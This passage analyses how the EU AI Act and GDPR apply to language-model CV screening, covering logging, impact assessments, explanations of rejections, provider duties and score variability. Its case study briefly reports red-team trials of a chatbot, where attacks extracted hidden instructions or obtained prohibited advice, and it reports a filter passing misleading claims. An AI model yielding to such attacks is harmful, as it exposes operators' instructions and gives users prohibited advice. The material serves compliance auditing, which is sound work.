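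The purposes still give some guidance. The log should probably record the versions of the language model and the prompt, because a log that omitted either would hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification. If a recruiter resubmits a CV, the log should show both runs, because a record of only the latest score would hide the variability that the employer is supposed to monitor.

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions subject to internal governance rules keep these logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law.

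The Act does not define "control", so it can be unclear who must keep the logs when a service runs on someone else's servers. If recruiters can only see scores on the firm's website, the firm seems to control the logs. But if the firm processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, the employer can normally give it instructions about those data, which suggests that the employer controls the logs. Each side might assume that the other is keeping the records. A contract can settle this by specifying what the firm stores and how the employer can export it. The developer of the underlying language model may also hold records of each request, but neither article covers it if it is only a supplier.

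Six months is a minimum and may be too short for recruitment, because time limits for discrimination claims differ between member states and some are longer. An employer that deletes everything as soon as it is allowed to may later be unable to show how it treated an applicant.

### Keeping logs under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. A log of applicants' scores contains personal data. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where EU or national law provides otherwise.

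The conflict is limited because the GDPR does not set a retention period in months. Under the GDPR, how long an organisation may keep data depends on why it needs them, and from December 2027 a legal duty to keep logs will be one good reason. If a rejected applicant asks the employer to erase all data after three months, the employer can probably keep the log entry, since the GDPR's right to erasure exempts data that an organisation must process under a legal obligation. A national rule with a shorter fixed period for applicants' data would probably take precedence over the six-month minimum. After that minimum has passed, the employer needs another reason to keep the entry, such as defending itself against a possible claim.

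The GDPR also limits what goes into the log. An applicant number, the score, the time and the system version may be enough for most purposes, without the name or the full CV. But once the employer has deleted a CV, it cannot run that CV again. The log would show that the applicant scored 72 on Monday and 67 on Tuesday, but nobody could find out what further runs would have produced.

Keeping real CVs for testing is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. The employer can avoid needing one by using fictitious CVs for a monthly check. Fictitious CVs are less helpful when an applicant complains, so it would be sensible to keep that person's CV and the job description until the dispute is over.

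### Assessments before the first use

The employer will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment before it starts screening. The GDPR already requires one when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and gives systematic automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people as an example. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the information from the instructions for use in this assessment.

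The quality of the assessment therefore depends partly on the provider. If the provider declares how much scores vary, the employer can estimate how many applicants near a cut-off might get a different result on another run, and plan for it. Without that declaration, the employer still has to assess the risk, and would need to run its own tests or explain why it went ahead without them.

The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 applies to fewer deployers. Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry one out for any Annex III system except those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. Any deployer of a system that assesses people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, must also carry one out. An ordinary private employer is outside this group. A bank must assess its credit-scoring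 system but not its CV-screening system.

If a private hospital provides a public service, Article 27 seems to cover its recruitment software as well as its medical systems, because the article refers to the type of deployer and does not require a link between the system and the service.

According to the consolidated text in Eduverse, the assessment must contain six elements. For a town hall that screens applicants for clerical posts, they would be:

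- a description of its recruitment process and the system's place in it
- the period and frequency of use
- the groups of people likely to be affected, such as applicants with foreign qualifications
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's instructions
- the way it will carry out human oversight
- the measures it will take if a risk materialises, including internal governance and a complaints procedure

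The town hall must complete this assessment before first use and update it if any element changes. In similar cases, the town hall may rely on an earlier assessment or on one done by the provider. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed questionnaire.

Two amendments of July 2026 reduce the paperwork for the fundamental rights assessment. Previously, it had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. Under the European Union's amending Regulation, the deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the AI Office's questionnaire template must allow for this. The town hall can therefore describe its recruitment process once, but it must still add whatever the data protection assessment leaves out.

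The Commission planned to issue the template with guidelines during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and proposes key elements for a model template. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published a study in January 2026, based on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in areas including employment.

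Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database before they begin. Under Article 26(8), they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. The duty to register use also covers "persons acting on their behalf" under Article 49(3), which could include a recruitment agency that screens applicants for the town hall. The entry contains summaries of both impact assessments, so applicants can look up the risks the town hall identified, but usually not those identified by a private company.

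### Explaining a rejection

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination seems likely to meet this test.

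The right in Article 86 covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so it still applies when a recruiter is involved. The GDPR already gives people a right to information about decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so it will probably matter most when a person made the final decision with the help of a score.

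If the employer rejects the applicant who scored 67 on Tuesday, it would have to explain that the system ranked the applications and that recruiters read from the top and stopped before reaching this one. If the system had also scored the same CV at 72 on Monday, the employer's choice of Tuesday's run would seem to be a main element of the decision. The Act does not address this situation, but an explanation that omitted Monday's run would be hard to call meaningful.

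Handing over the system's written justification would not be enough, because it does not record what the recruiters did. It also may not accurately describe how the language model arrived at the score. The model generates the justification in the same variable way as the score, so another run might give other reasons. The employer should at least keep the justification from the run it relied on, so that it does not later generate a new one and present it as the original.

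Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. An applicant who asks after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The applicant still has a right to an explanation, but the employer might have little left to base it on.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's obligations in any of these circumstances:

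- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rule on names allows the parties to allocate the obligations differently by contract, so a parent company that offers the screening system under its own brand could agree with the software firm that the firm will remain responsible. The other two rules contain no such allowance. The role changes automatically, without a decision by an authority. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the provider's decision about whether a system is high-risk can also affect companies that later modify or rebrand it.

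The employer would then need everything in the provider's file, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a declaration, a CE marking (which a provider uses to indicate conformity) and an entry in the EU database. The program that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested generated 126 separate requirements for the open-source CV tool from 24 articles. The number depends on how the program divides up the law, but it gives some idea of the work involved.

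An organisation that builds a system for its own use is in the same position from the start. It can be a provider without selling anything, because putting the system into service under its own name is enough, and Article 3(11) counts supply "for own use" as putting into service. If the employer's IT department connected a rented language model to its recruitment database and wrote a scoring prompt, the employer would be both provider and deployer. Hiring a contractor to write the software would probably make no difference. An internal tool may have no name on it, but it would be odd if that exempted the employer from the provider's duties.

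An employer that builds its own screening system gets better access to information about the language model. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to companies that integrate the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits well enough to meet their own obligations. An employer that only subscribes to a finished screening system is not entitled to this documentation.

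### What the first provider must hand over

When another company becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider loses that role for the specific system concerned. It must cooperate closely with its successor. The original Act already required it to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access, and the European Union's amendments made this more concrete. Where relevant, the original provider must now:

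- make available enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty is still subject to trade secret and intellectual property protections, so the software firm could perhaps offer a test environment without revealing its source code.

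An exception applies if the original provider has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that rules out recruitment in its terms can use this exception against an employer that screens CVs with the chatbot anyway. The employer would then have to write the technical documentation with little help. The software firm in the main example seems unable to use the exception, because its system was already high-risk and so cannot be turned into a high-risk one.

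Strangely, these rules give an employer that follows the instructions nothing but those instructions, while one that substantially modifies the system gets the technical documentation, a list of failure modes and a chance to test it. Much of that extra information would help an ordinary deployer monitor the system, and the deployer is free to ask for the same access in its contract.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that information gaps already exist between model developers, system providers and deployers, that AI agents widen them, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem when responsibility is spread across many companies. Agents carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. A CV scorer is much simpler, but part of the argument still applies to it. If the model's developer makes an unannounced change, the software firm cannot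 pass on a failure mode it has not discovered, so better disclosure rules would help only if someone in the chain had done the testing.

### Three changes to the CV-screening system

**Changing the prompt.** The job description is input, so the employer can rewrite it for every vacancy and remain a deployer. The employer also remains a deployer when it changes settings that the firm offers its customers, such as giving experience more weight than education, provided that the firm's conformity assessment covered them. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

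A free-text box for "additional instructions" is riskier, because the firm cannot have tested everything customers might write in it. If the employer tells the model to favour applicants who live nearby, the declared accuracy figures may no longer hold, and the new criterion could disadvantage ethnic groups concentrated in other districts. If the firm's instructions prohibit such criteria, the employer breaches Article 26(1). The employer may also become the provider, depending on how much the change affects compliance. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same box would be very unlikely to make it the provider.

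**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on additional examples, such as the CVs and appraisals of people the employer hired in the past. It changes the model's parameters, so it can alter any score, including scores for applicants who do not resemble anyone in the new data. If managers gave men better appraisals, the model may learn to prefer men. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for bias, but the firm's file will contain nothing about this employer's past hires.

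The employer would very probably become the provider unless the firm had planned for such fine-tuning and assessed its effects. If the employer asked the firm to do the fine-tuning instead, the firm would remain the provider as long as the system stayed under its name. The firm would then have to carry out a new conformity assessment if the modification was substantial. Article 43(4) requires this even if only the existing customer continues to use the modified system.

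An employer may also use the tool for promotions without changing the software. If existing staff apply for an advertised internal post, this use may still fall within an intended purpose of selecting applicants, depending on how the provider worded it. Scoring everyone in a department to decide whom to promote is different, because Annex III covers promotion decisions separately, in point 4(b). A provider that tested its system on job applications may also have no evidence that it works on long-serving employees, whose old CVs contain little about their recent work.

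As with selecting staff for redundancy, the employer would be using the system outside its instructions, but would become the provider only if the new use counted as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines that as "a change to an AI system". Read literally, this requires a change to the system itself, and giving it different CVs does not change it. However, the definition expressly includes changes that modify the intended purpose, and the literal reading would mean that no company had to prepare technical documentation for a high-risk use.

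The literal reading seems slightly stronger because Article 25(1) has a separate rule for changes of purpose, which legislators limited to systems that were not high-risk before. An employer that does not want to rely on that reading can ask the firm to include promotions in the intended purpose. The firm would then have to test and document that use before the employer began scoring its staff.

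## The case that a variable system can be documented as conforming

Those who argue that a variable system can conform read the Act as requiring an appropriate level of performance and a true description of it. They find no provision that requires a system to give the same output twice. If the software firm declares that two runs differ by no more than 3 points in 95% of cases, scores of 72 on Monday and 67 on Tuesday do not make the declaration false, because it allows for larger differences in the other 5%.

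### What has to stay consistent

Article 15(1) comes closest to such a provision. In the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". "Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the level of each must stay consistent. If a screening system agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of CVs in January and again in October, it meets this requirement even if it agrees with them on different CVs. It fails if its agreement drops to 70%, even if it always gives a resubmitted CV the same score.

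Article 15(3) supports this reading because it requires the provider to declare levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. A level of accuracy describes a large number of scores, not a single one.

Article 9(6) is harder to satisfy. It requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", and because it doesn't limit consistency to levels, an opponent could read it as requiring repeatable outputs. The best answer is in Article 3(18), which defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under that definition, a system performs consistently if it keeps that ability, and how much its scores may vary depends on what they are used for. If the scores only set a reading order and recruiters read 100 of 300 CVs, an applicant who drops from 12th to 19th place loses nothing. But if 70 is a pass mark, an applicant whose score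 drops from 72 to 67 misses an interview. The same variation in scores could therefore satisfy Article 9(6) for one intended purpose and breach it for the other.

The strongest support for this view is Article 9(8), which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The firm might decide before testing that its system must agree with recruiters on at least 80% of CVs. That threshold allows up to one wrong result in five, and it would be strange to allow wrong results but prohibit variable ones. Still, the phrase "probabilistic thresholds" does not prove that legislators had repeated runs in mind. A system that never varies also has an error rate, and engineers also use "threshold" for the confidence level at which a classifier returns a positive result. The safer conclusion is that a provider can use statistics to demonstrate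 conformity.

Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, gives limited support. It mentions varying levels of autonomy, but a system can work without human involvement and still give the same output for the same input. It also mentions possible adaptiveness after deployment, but this concerns lasting change, not differences between one run and the next. The definition gives more support when read with Article 15(4), which regulates high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Such a system will eventually score the same CV differently. Since the Act permits these systems, it cannot contain a general rule that outputs must stay identical over time.

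The European Union's amending Regulation did not change the wording of these provisions, but its recital 37 lists unpredictable model behaviour as a risk alongside bias and poor accuracy. Under Article 9(5), the provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and control those it cannot eliminate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Unpredictability would then be something to reduce and report, like bias. But recitals are not binding, and this one mainly explains how the Act fits with the product laws in Annex I.

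Article 9(5) also prevents the firm from declaring a wide spread without trying to reduce it. If the runs are independent, scoring each CV nine times and averaging the results cuts the typical spread to a third. The firm would need a good reason not to do this, unless it did something equally effective.

Article 15 is still not well drafted. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in its rules on robustness and cybersecurity. The argument for conformity is more convincing when it relies on several articles together than when it relies on the phrase "in those respects" alone.

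### A claim about many outputs

On this reading, "the system behaves as described" is a claim about how often each possible result occurs over many cases and runs. Let p be the chance that a run on a particular CV gives the right result, taking the verdict of experienced recruiters as right. The system's accuracy is the average of p over the kind of CVs it is meant to assess.

In a system that never varies, p is either 0 or 1 for every CV, while in a system built on a language model it might be 0.6 for some of them. The average can be 0.85 in both systems, and a tester would estimate it the same way in each, by picking CVs at random and running each one once. The Act already requires providers of fixed systems to declare such a number. There is no obvious reason why it should lose its meaning when some of the chance lies in the software and not only in who happens to apply.

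Diagnostic tests are a familiar example. A manufacturer might sell a test for an infection with a stated sensitivity of 90%, the share of infected people who test positive, and a specificity of 95%, the share of uninfected people who test negative. On average, ten out of every 100 infected people will get a wrong result, and the manufacturer cannot predict which ones. The stated figures are still accurate, but they would not be if a hospital tested 1,000 infected people and 300 of them tested negative.

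Regulation (EU) 2017/746, which governs in vitro diagnostic tests, lists repeatability and reproducibility among a test's performance characteristics, alongside sensitivity and specificity. European product law therefore already has a precedent for declaring how much a product's results vary.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a laboratory can usually use a better method to find out who was infected, but nobody can look up which applicants deserved an interview. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, accuracy, unlike robustness, presupposes a fixed standard. Run-to-run variability can also be measured without one, since the firm can count how often scores change without knowing the right score. In CV screening, variability may therefore be easier to document truthfully than accuracy.

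*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the Act's phrase "perform consistently" treats stable behaviour as if it were a character trait, but its proposed replacement, "documented performance metrics within specified tolerances", is close to this reading. Supporters of this reading would reply that Articles 9(8) and 15(3) in effect already require such metrics.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

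Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so reporting a true figure is not enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's request for harmonised standards defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers. The paper identifies four choices in judging whether accuracy is appropriate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold for acceptance.

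The main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Developers therefore also use recall, or sensitivity, and precision, the share of positive results that are correct. High recall means few missed cancers, and high precision means few healthy people sent for unnecessary examinations. Deciding which matters more is a value judgement, because test data cannot determine how many unnecessary examinations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. It is also a technical choice, because someone has to express the answer as a formula.

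The same problem arises with CVs. Suppose 400 people apply and experienced recruiters would want to interview 40 of them. A system that recommended nobody would be right about 360 applicants, an accuracy of 90%. A system that recommended 50 people, including 30 of the 40, would be right about 370, or 92.5%. The accuracy figures are close, but only the second system is useful. Its recall is 75% and its precision 60%. Imperfect recall harms the ten good applicants it missed, while imperfect precision mostly wastes recruiters' time.

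Developers often combine precision and recall in a single number, the F-score, which has a setting for their relative importance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outsiders then find it difficult to work out how much weight each received, and they see advantages in reporting the metrics separately. The same applies to a variable system's consistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, keeps consistency across equivalent inputs as a separate metric and avoids a composite score. It also calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin, much as Article 9(8) requires metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance.

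The characteristics that a developer chooses to represent accurately in the test data affect which groups' errors the test can detect. A test set can have the right proportions of men and women and of each age group but still contain too few older women to reveal a problem specific to them.

The developer must also estimate how uncertain the result is. A common method, bootstrapping, redraws many test sets from the same data and records how much the metric changes. If the firm has scored each CV only once, bootstrapping will not show how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the estimate.

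The most obvious value judgement is where to set the threshold, such as whether software should match the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this depends on the software's role. Software that replaces a specialist's check-up may need to outperform specialists, while a lower level may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Similarly, a CV score needs a stricter threshold if it determines which candidates pass than if it only determines the order in which CVs are read. In January 2026, European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-2, the standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that it will mainly prescribe procedures and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement authorities.

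*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority, rather than the provider, publicly set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound did not exceed the limit. Anyone could repeat the test and refute the certificate, which is hard to do with a file that only describes procedures.

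The proposal shows what statistical proof of conformity might look like, but it is not ready for CV screening. Its tools measure how a system's output changes when the input changes slightly, not how it varies when the input is identical. Their statistical assumption often fails for language models when the changes are typing errors. The Act does not assign anyone to set thresholds for recruitment, so for now the software firm chooses its own, and an authority can only challenge them afterwards.

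Most of these difficulties apply equally to a system that never varies. Run-to-run variability requires an additional metric and threshold, but it does not seem to make any of the four choices impossible.

### The applicant behind the average

The main objection to this view is that each applicant is judged on a single run of the system. She may be rejected when a run on another day would have given her an interview, even though nothing about her explains the difference. This can happen even if the declared accuracy is excellent and the employer has followed every instruction.

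Accuracy figures do hide this, as the earlier comparison of two systems with 85% accuracy showed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an AI agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks as "far more manageable" than one that succeeds unpredictably 60% of the time at every task, and therefore measures consistency separately from accuracy.

The provider can also declare average per-case consistency, but that average doesn't show how inconsistency is spread across applicants. Suppose one system is effectively as likely to pass as to fail one applicant in ten, and always gives the others the same result. In a second system, every applicant has a 2.6% chance of getting their less usual result. In both systems, two runs disagree for about 5% of applicants. The applicants with even odds in the first system will mostly be near the pass mark, where the score matters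 most.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) offers two measures that would reveal this difference. The paper studies disagreement between different models of similar accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. The conflict ratio is the share of models that give the less common answer about one person, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. If an applicant passes in 12 runs out of 20 and fails in 8, the ratio is 0.4. δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. With δ set at 0.2, δ-ambiguity would be 10% for the system with the coin tosses and zero for the other.

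Their experiments also weaken the objection by showing that a fixed system can be arbitrary too. On a US dataset used to predict reoffending, an exhaustive search found more than two million simple decision trees of comparable accuracy. For about 52% of the people, at least one tree gave a different answer from the others. The developer could just as reasonably have chosen any of these trees, but because each one always repeats its own answers, the arbitrariness is harder to notice. A fixed system does at least give an applicant the same result each time, so recruiters cannot resubmit a favourite's CV until it passes.

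Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires information at this level. Annex IV(3) refers to degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and Article 13(3)(b)(v) uses similar words for the instructions for use, but only "when appropriate". Their reading is possible but strained, because a provider cannot know who will apply to its customers, as they partly concede, and "specific persons" may mean kinds of people. Article 15(3) seems a better basis, because it requires the provider to declare the "relevant" accuracy metrics. It is difficult to argue that per-case consistency is irrelevant for a system with a pass mark and variable scores.

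They also recommend that deployers use conflict ratios to identify doubtful cases and have people decide them, though they acknowledge that the Act does not currently require this. An employer could do something similar by running every CV through the system several times and having a recruiter read those that pass in some runs and fail in others. The declaration would then help the applicant who scored 72 and 67, because a recruiter would read her CV.

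Without some such step, the reply only partly succeeds. It shows that the firm can describe the arbitrariness truthfully, including how many applicants face a nearly random decision. But describing those decisions does not make them fair, and the applicants may never see the description. Whether so much variability is "appropriate" under Article 15(1) remains open, and an authority could find it inappropriate even if every figure in the file were correct.

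### What the view needs to be true

This view works in practice only if the firm can measure variation in the system that customers use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening process in which software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a comparable form, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. Variation can enter at more than one of these stages, so repeated tests of the language model alone could miss some of it.

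Repeated runs also reveal only one kind of arbitrariness. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that models trained on the same data agreed with each other far too often about cases that were coin tosses. Likewise, a prompt might give stable scores even though an equally sensible prompt would rank the applicants differently. How much real systems vary has to be measured, and how many runs that takes is a statistical question.

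The variation must also remain stable, so that the declared spread holds for next month's applicants as well as for the test CVs, even if individual scores move. The software firm does not fully control this, because it rents the model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the developers and compliance staff of a partner bank, conclude that providers who rely on another company's model may struggle to obtain the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance, both before and after launch. The firm can still detect a change by repeating its tests, because sampling the outputs requires no access to the model's internals. It has to keep repeating them, because a spread measured on one model proves little about a later model that the developer substitutes for it.

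Finally, the employer has to receive the description. An authority may accept figures that appear only in the technical documentation, but the employer cannot use them to set a pass mark or decide which CVs need a second look.

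## The case that the Act does not fit variable systems

Some critics argue that the Act's requirements assume repeatable behaviour, and that engineers must translate them into measurable checks before any provider can comply. Others argue that certain high-risk AI systems cannot currently comply, because their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. The software firm in the example would have to spend engineering time on the first problem, but if the second applied to its system, it would have to keep that system off the market.

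### Requirements that need translating

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) argue for translating the Act's requirements. In their view, legislators wrote Articles 8 to 15 for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates a borrower's chance of default. The articles therefore assume a limited range of outputs, the same output for the same input, training data with a traceable source, and decisions whose logic a person can follow. Systems built on language models do not meet any of these four assumptions.

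Paul and Nandy checked the Act article by article to see whether an engineering team could implement each requirement as written for a variable system. They found seven gaps where a team could not.

| Gap | Article | The difficulty | What the proposed checks look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output non-determinism | 10 | The same input gives different outputs, and a system that looks up documents may add different ones to the prompt each time | A record of the context behind each request |
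| Training-data provenance | 11 and 53 | A company that builds on a rented model cannot document the data behind it | The model developer's summary of its training data, and source records for the company's own data |
| Continuous conformity | 9 | Edits to prompts or document collections change behaviour without clearly counting as substantial modifications | Signs that components or outputs have changed |
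| Oversight at speed | 14 | An agent can act within seconds, before anyone can step in | A level of human review that suits each type of action |
| Open-ended robustness | 15 | "Appropriate" supplies no pass rate for free text | Results of simulated attacks, against a declared threshold |
| Emergent risk | 9 | Nobody can list the risks of an ability that nobody foresaw | Monthly tests for new abilities |
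| Generative fairness | 10 | Free text has no single outcome to compare between groups | Changes in tone, caution and similar features when only the person's characteristics change |

The list deliberately includes only gaps that current open-source tools can check. It omits two questions that matter for CV screening: how detailed the logs must be when the same input can produce different outputs, and how to explain an output that could have been different.

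To close the gaps, Paul and Nandy propose 43 checks that run automatically before release, at release and during use. Nine cover robustness, eight cover the risk register, five cover output monitoring, and data records, oversight and logging have seven each. Each check passes or fails, and produces a record that cites the relevant article.

A pass or a fail requires numbers that the Act leaves open. For robustness, the paper sets the threshold with a formula:

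threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor is a minimum based on the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Suppose the software firm applied this formula to its scores. It claims that 95% of repeat runs stay within 3 points of each other, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and accepts a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 92%, so a release in which only 91% of repeat runs stay within 3 points fails.

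The provider records all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This is clearly better than a pass mark that appears only in a script. But the baseline is the provider's own claim, so a modest claim makes the test easy to pass unless the floor is demanding. The provider also largely chooses the floor until a harmonised standard supplies one.

A declared number can also be ambiguous. One check calculates how many answers staff must review to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". If this means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% of answers are bad, 59 answers are enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, about 380 are needed. The company in the paper's main case study reviewed 50 a day, which is close to the first figure but far below the second.

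Defenders of the Act can accept most of this. Article 9(8) already tells providers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, so a provider that declares a threshold is following the Act rather than filling a gap in it. EU drafters also use different wording when they want repeatable outputs. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) compares the AI Act with rules on medicines and medical devices, and finds only one text that mentions identical outputs. That text, a consultation draft of Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines, covers only "models with a deterministic output" and excludes language models from critical uses, but the drafting group has since discussed admitting generative models.

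A narrower complaint is still valid. A firm cannot tell from Article 15 alone what to measure or what result is good enough, and someone has to do the kind of work that Paul and Nandy describe.

### Two case studies

Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two systems in commercial use and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. Their main case is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and is high-risk because of its connection with creditworthiness. It draws on 84,000 documents and answers 12,000 queries a day. The manual audit found eight problems, and the automated checks found the same eight:

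- The company rebuilt the document collection without reassessing the risks. Over three rebuilds, the rate of made-up content in answers to 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.
- It did not log the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. If two identical queries produced contradictory advice, no record would distinguish them.
- Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers.
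- Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. In a trial with 200 attacks, the success rate was 23% for extracting its hidden instructions and 8% for obtaining prohibited advice.
- A third of the 42,000 examples in its fine-tuning data had no recorded source.
- Nobody had tested it for bias. When 500 queries differed only in the customer's apparent characteristics, three of eight features of the answers changed significantly, including how strongly the chatbot recommended something.
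- The risk register omitted an ability that the model had gained through fine-tuning.
- Three edits to the prompt went through without a compliance review.

The other system writes about 3,500 marketing texts a day, and both methods again found the same four problems. The texts lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires. Descriptions of beauty products varied with demographic characteristics, the company had not recorded what its fine-tuning material covered, and the safety filter let through 34% of 150 claims that were technically true but misleading. Only the missing mark is likely to breach the Act, because the system is not high-risk and Articles 10, 11 and 15 therefore do not apply to it.

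The chatbot audit took 72 hours by hand and 18 hours with the checks, a reported saving of 75%. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged. The paper gives no hours for the marketing system, and the 18 hours do not seem to include writing the checks. If writing them took 200 hours, a company that audited every quarter would need about a year to recover the time.

Two cases can show that a method works somewhere, but not how often it would miss a problem. Even if the twelve findings were a random sample of the problems auditors find, a method that caught all twelve could still miss about one in five such problems. Paul and Nandy do not say whether the checks existed before the manual audit or raised false alarms. They acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

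The chatbot is better evidence that documents go out of date. Its rate of made-up content had more than doubled, but its fact sheet still described the system as it was at launch.

The cases provide little evidence about repeatability. Only the unlogged temperature setting directly concerns variation between runs, and the problem there is a missing record. Nobody reports giving the chatbot the same query many times and counting the contradictory answers. The 7.1% figure is also unclear, because 7.1% of 500 is 35.5, which is not a whole number. It may be an average over several runs, but the paper does not give the number of runs.

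Most of the other problems, such as the missing bias tests, could also occur in software that always gives the same output for the same input. A team of auditors applied Articles 8 to 15 to a generative system by hand and identified specific failures within 72 hours. Unless they used thresholds of their own, the requirements were usable before anyone had translated them into code.

### Whether variability belongs under Article 10

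Paul and Nandy treat output variability as an issue under Article 10, on data governance. They argue that data governance assumes reproducibility, and that the documents a system retrieves while running are in effect part of its training data.

The definitions in Article 3, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, do not support this. Article 10(2) deals with the data that developers use to fit a system's parameters (training data), tune it (validation data) and evaluate it before it goes on the market (testing data). A CV that an employer submits for scoring is input data, which the Act defines separately from these three, and so is a document that the system looks up while scoring. If the model picks among likely words at random, that alone could produce the difference between Monday's score of 72 and Tuesday's 67.

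Variability fits better under Article 15, together with the testing rules in Article 9, than under the data governance rules in Article 10. A firm that treated variability as a matter of data governance could log every setting, keep every version of its documents and pass all seven data checks without learning how much its system's scores vary. Under Article 15(3), it must declare the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, where the employer can read them. Article 10 still matters for choosing test data, because test CVs that look nothing like the employer's applications will give a poor estimate of how much the system's scores vary.

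### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, concluding that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, which would keep them off the EU market. One of the agents they describe screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails.

Suppose such an agent also keeps a memory of which candidates recruiters chose and uses it to rank new applicants. After six months, it ranks applicants differently than it did at launch. Nobody planned the change or retrained the model, and the provider kept no copies of the agent's earlier memory. When an odd ranking appears, the provider cannot tell whether it reflects ordinary variation or a lasting change.

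The argument rests on four premises:

1. A provider must show that its system stays within the range of behaviour covered by the conformity assessment.
2. Some agents leave that range in ways the provider did not foresee, for example by accumulating memory or combining tools in new ways.
3. A provider that cannot reconstruct the agent's earlier states cannot tell such drift from normal variation.
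4. A provider in that position fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

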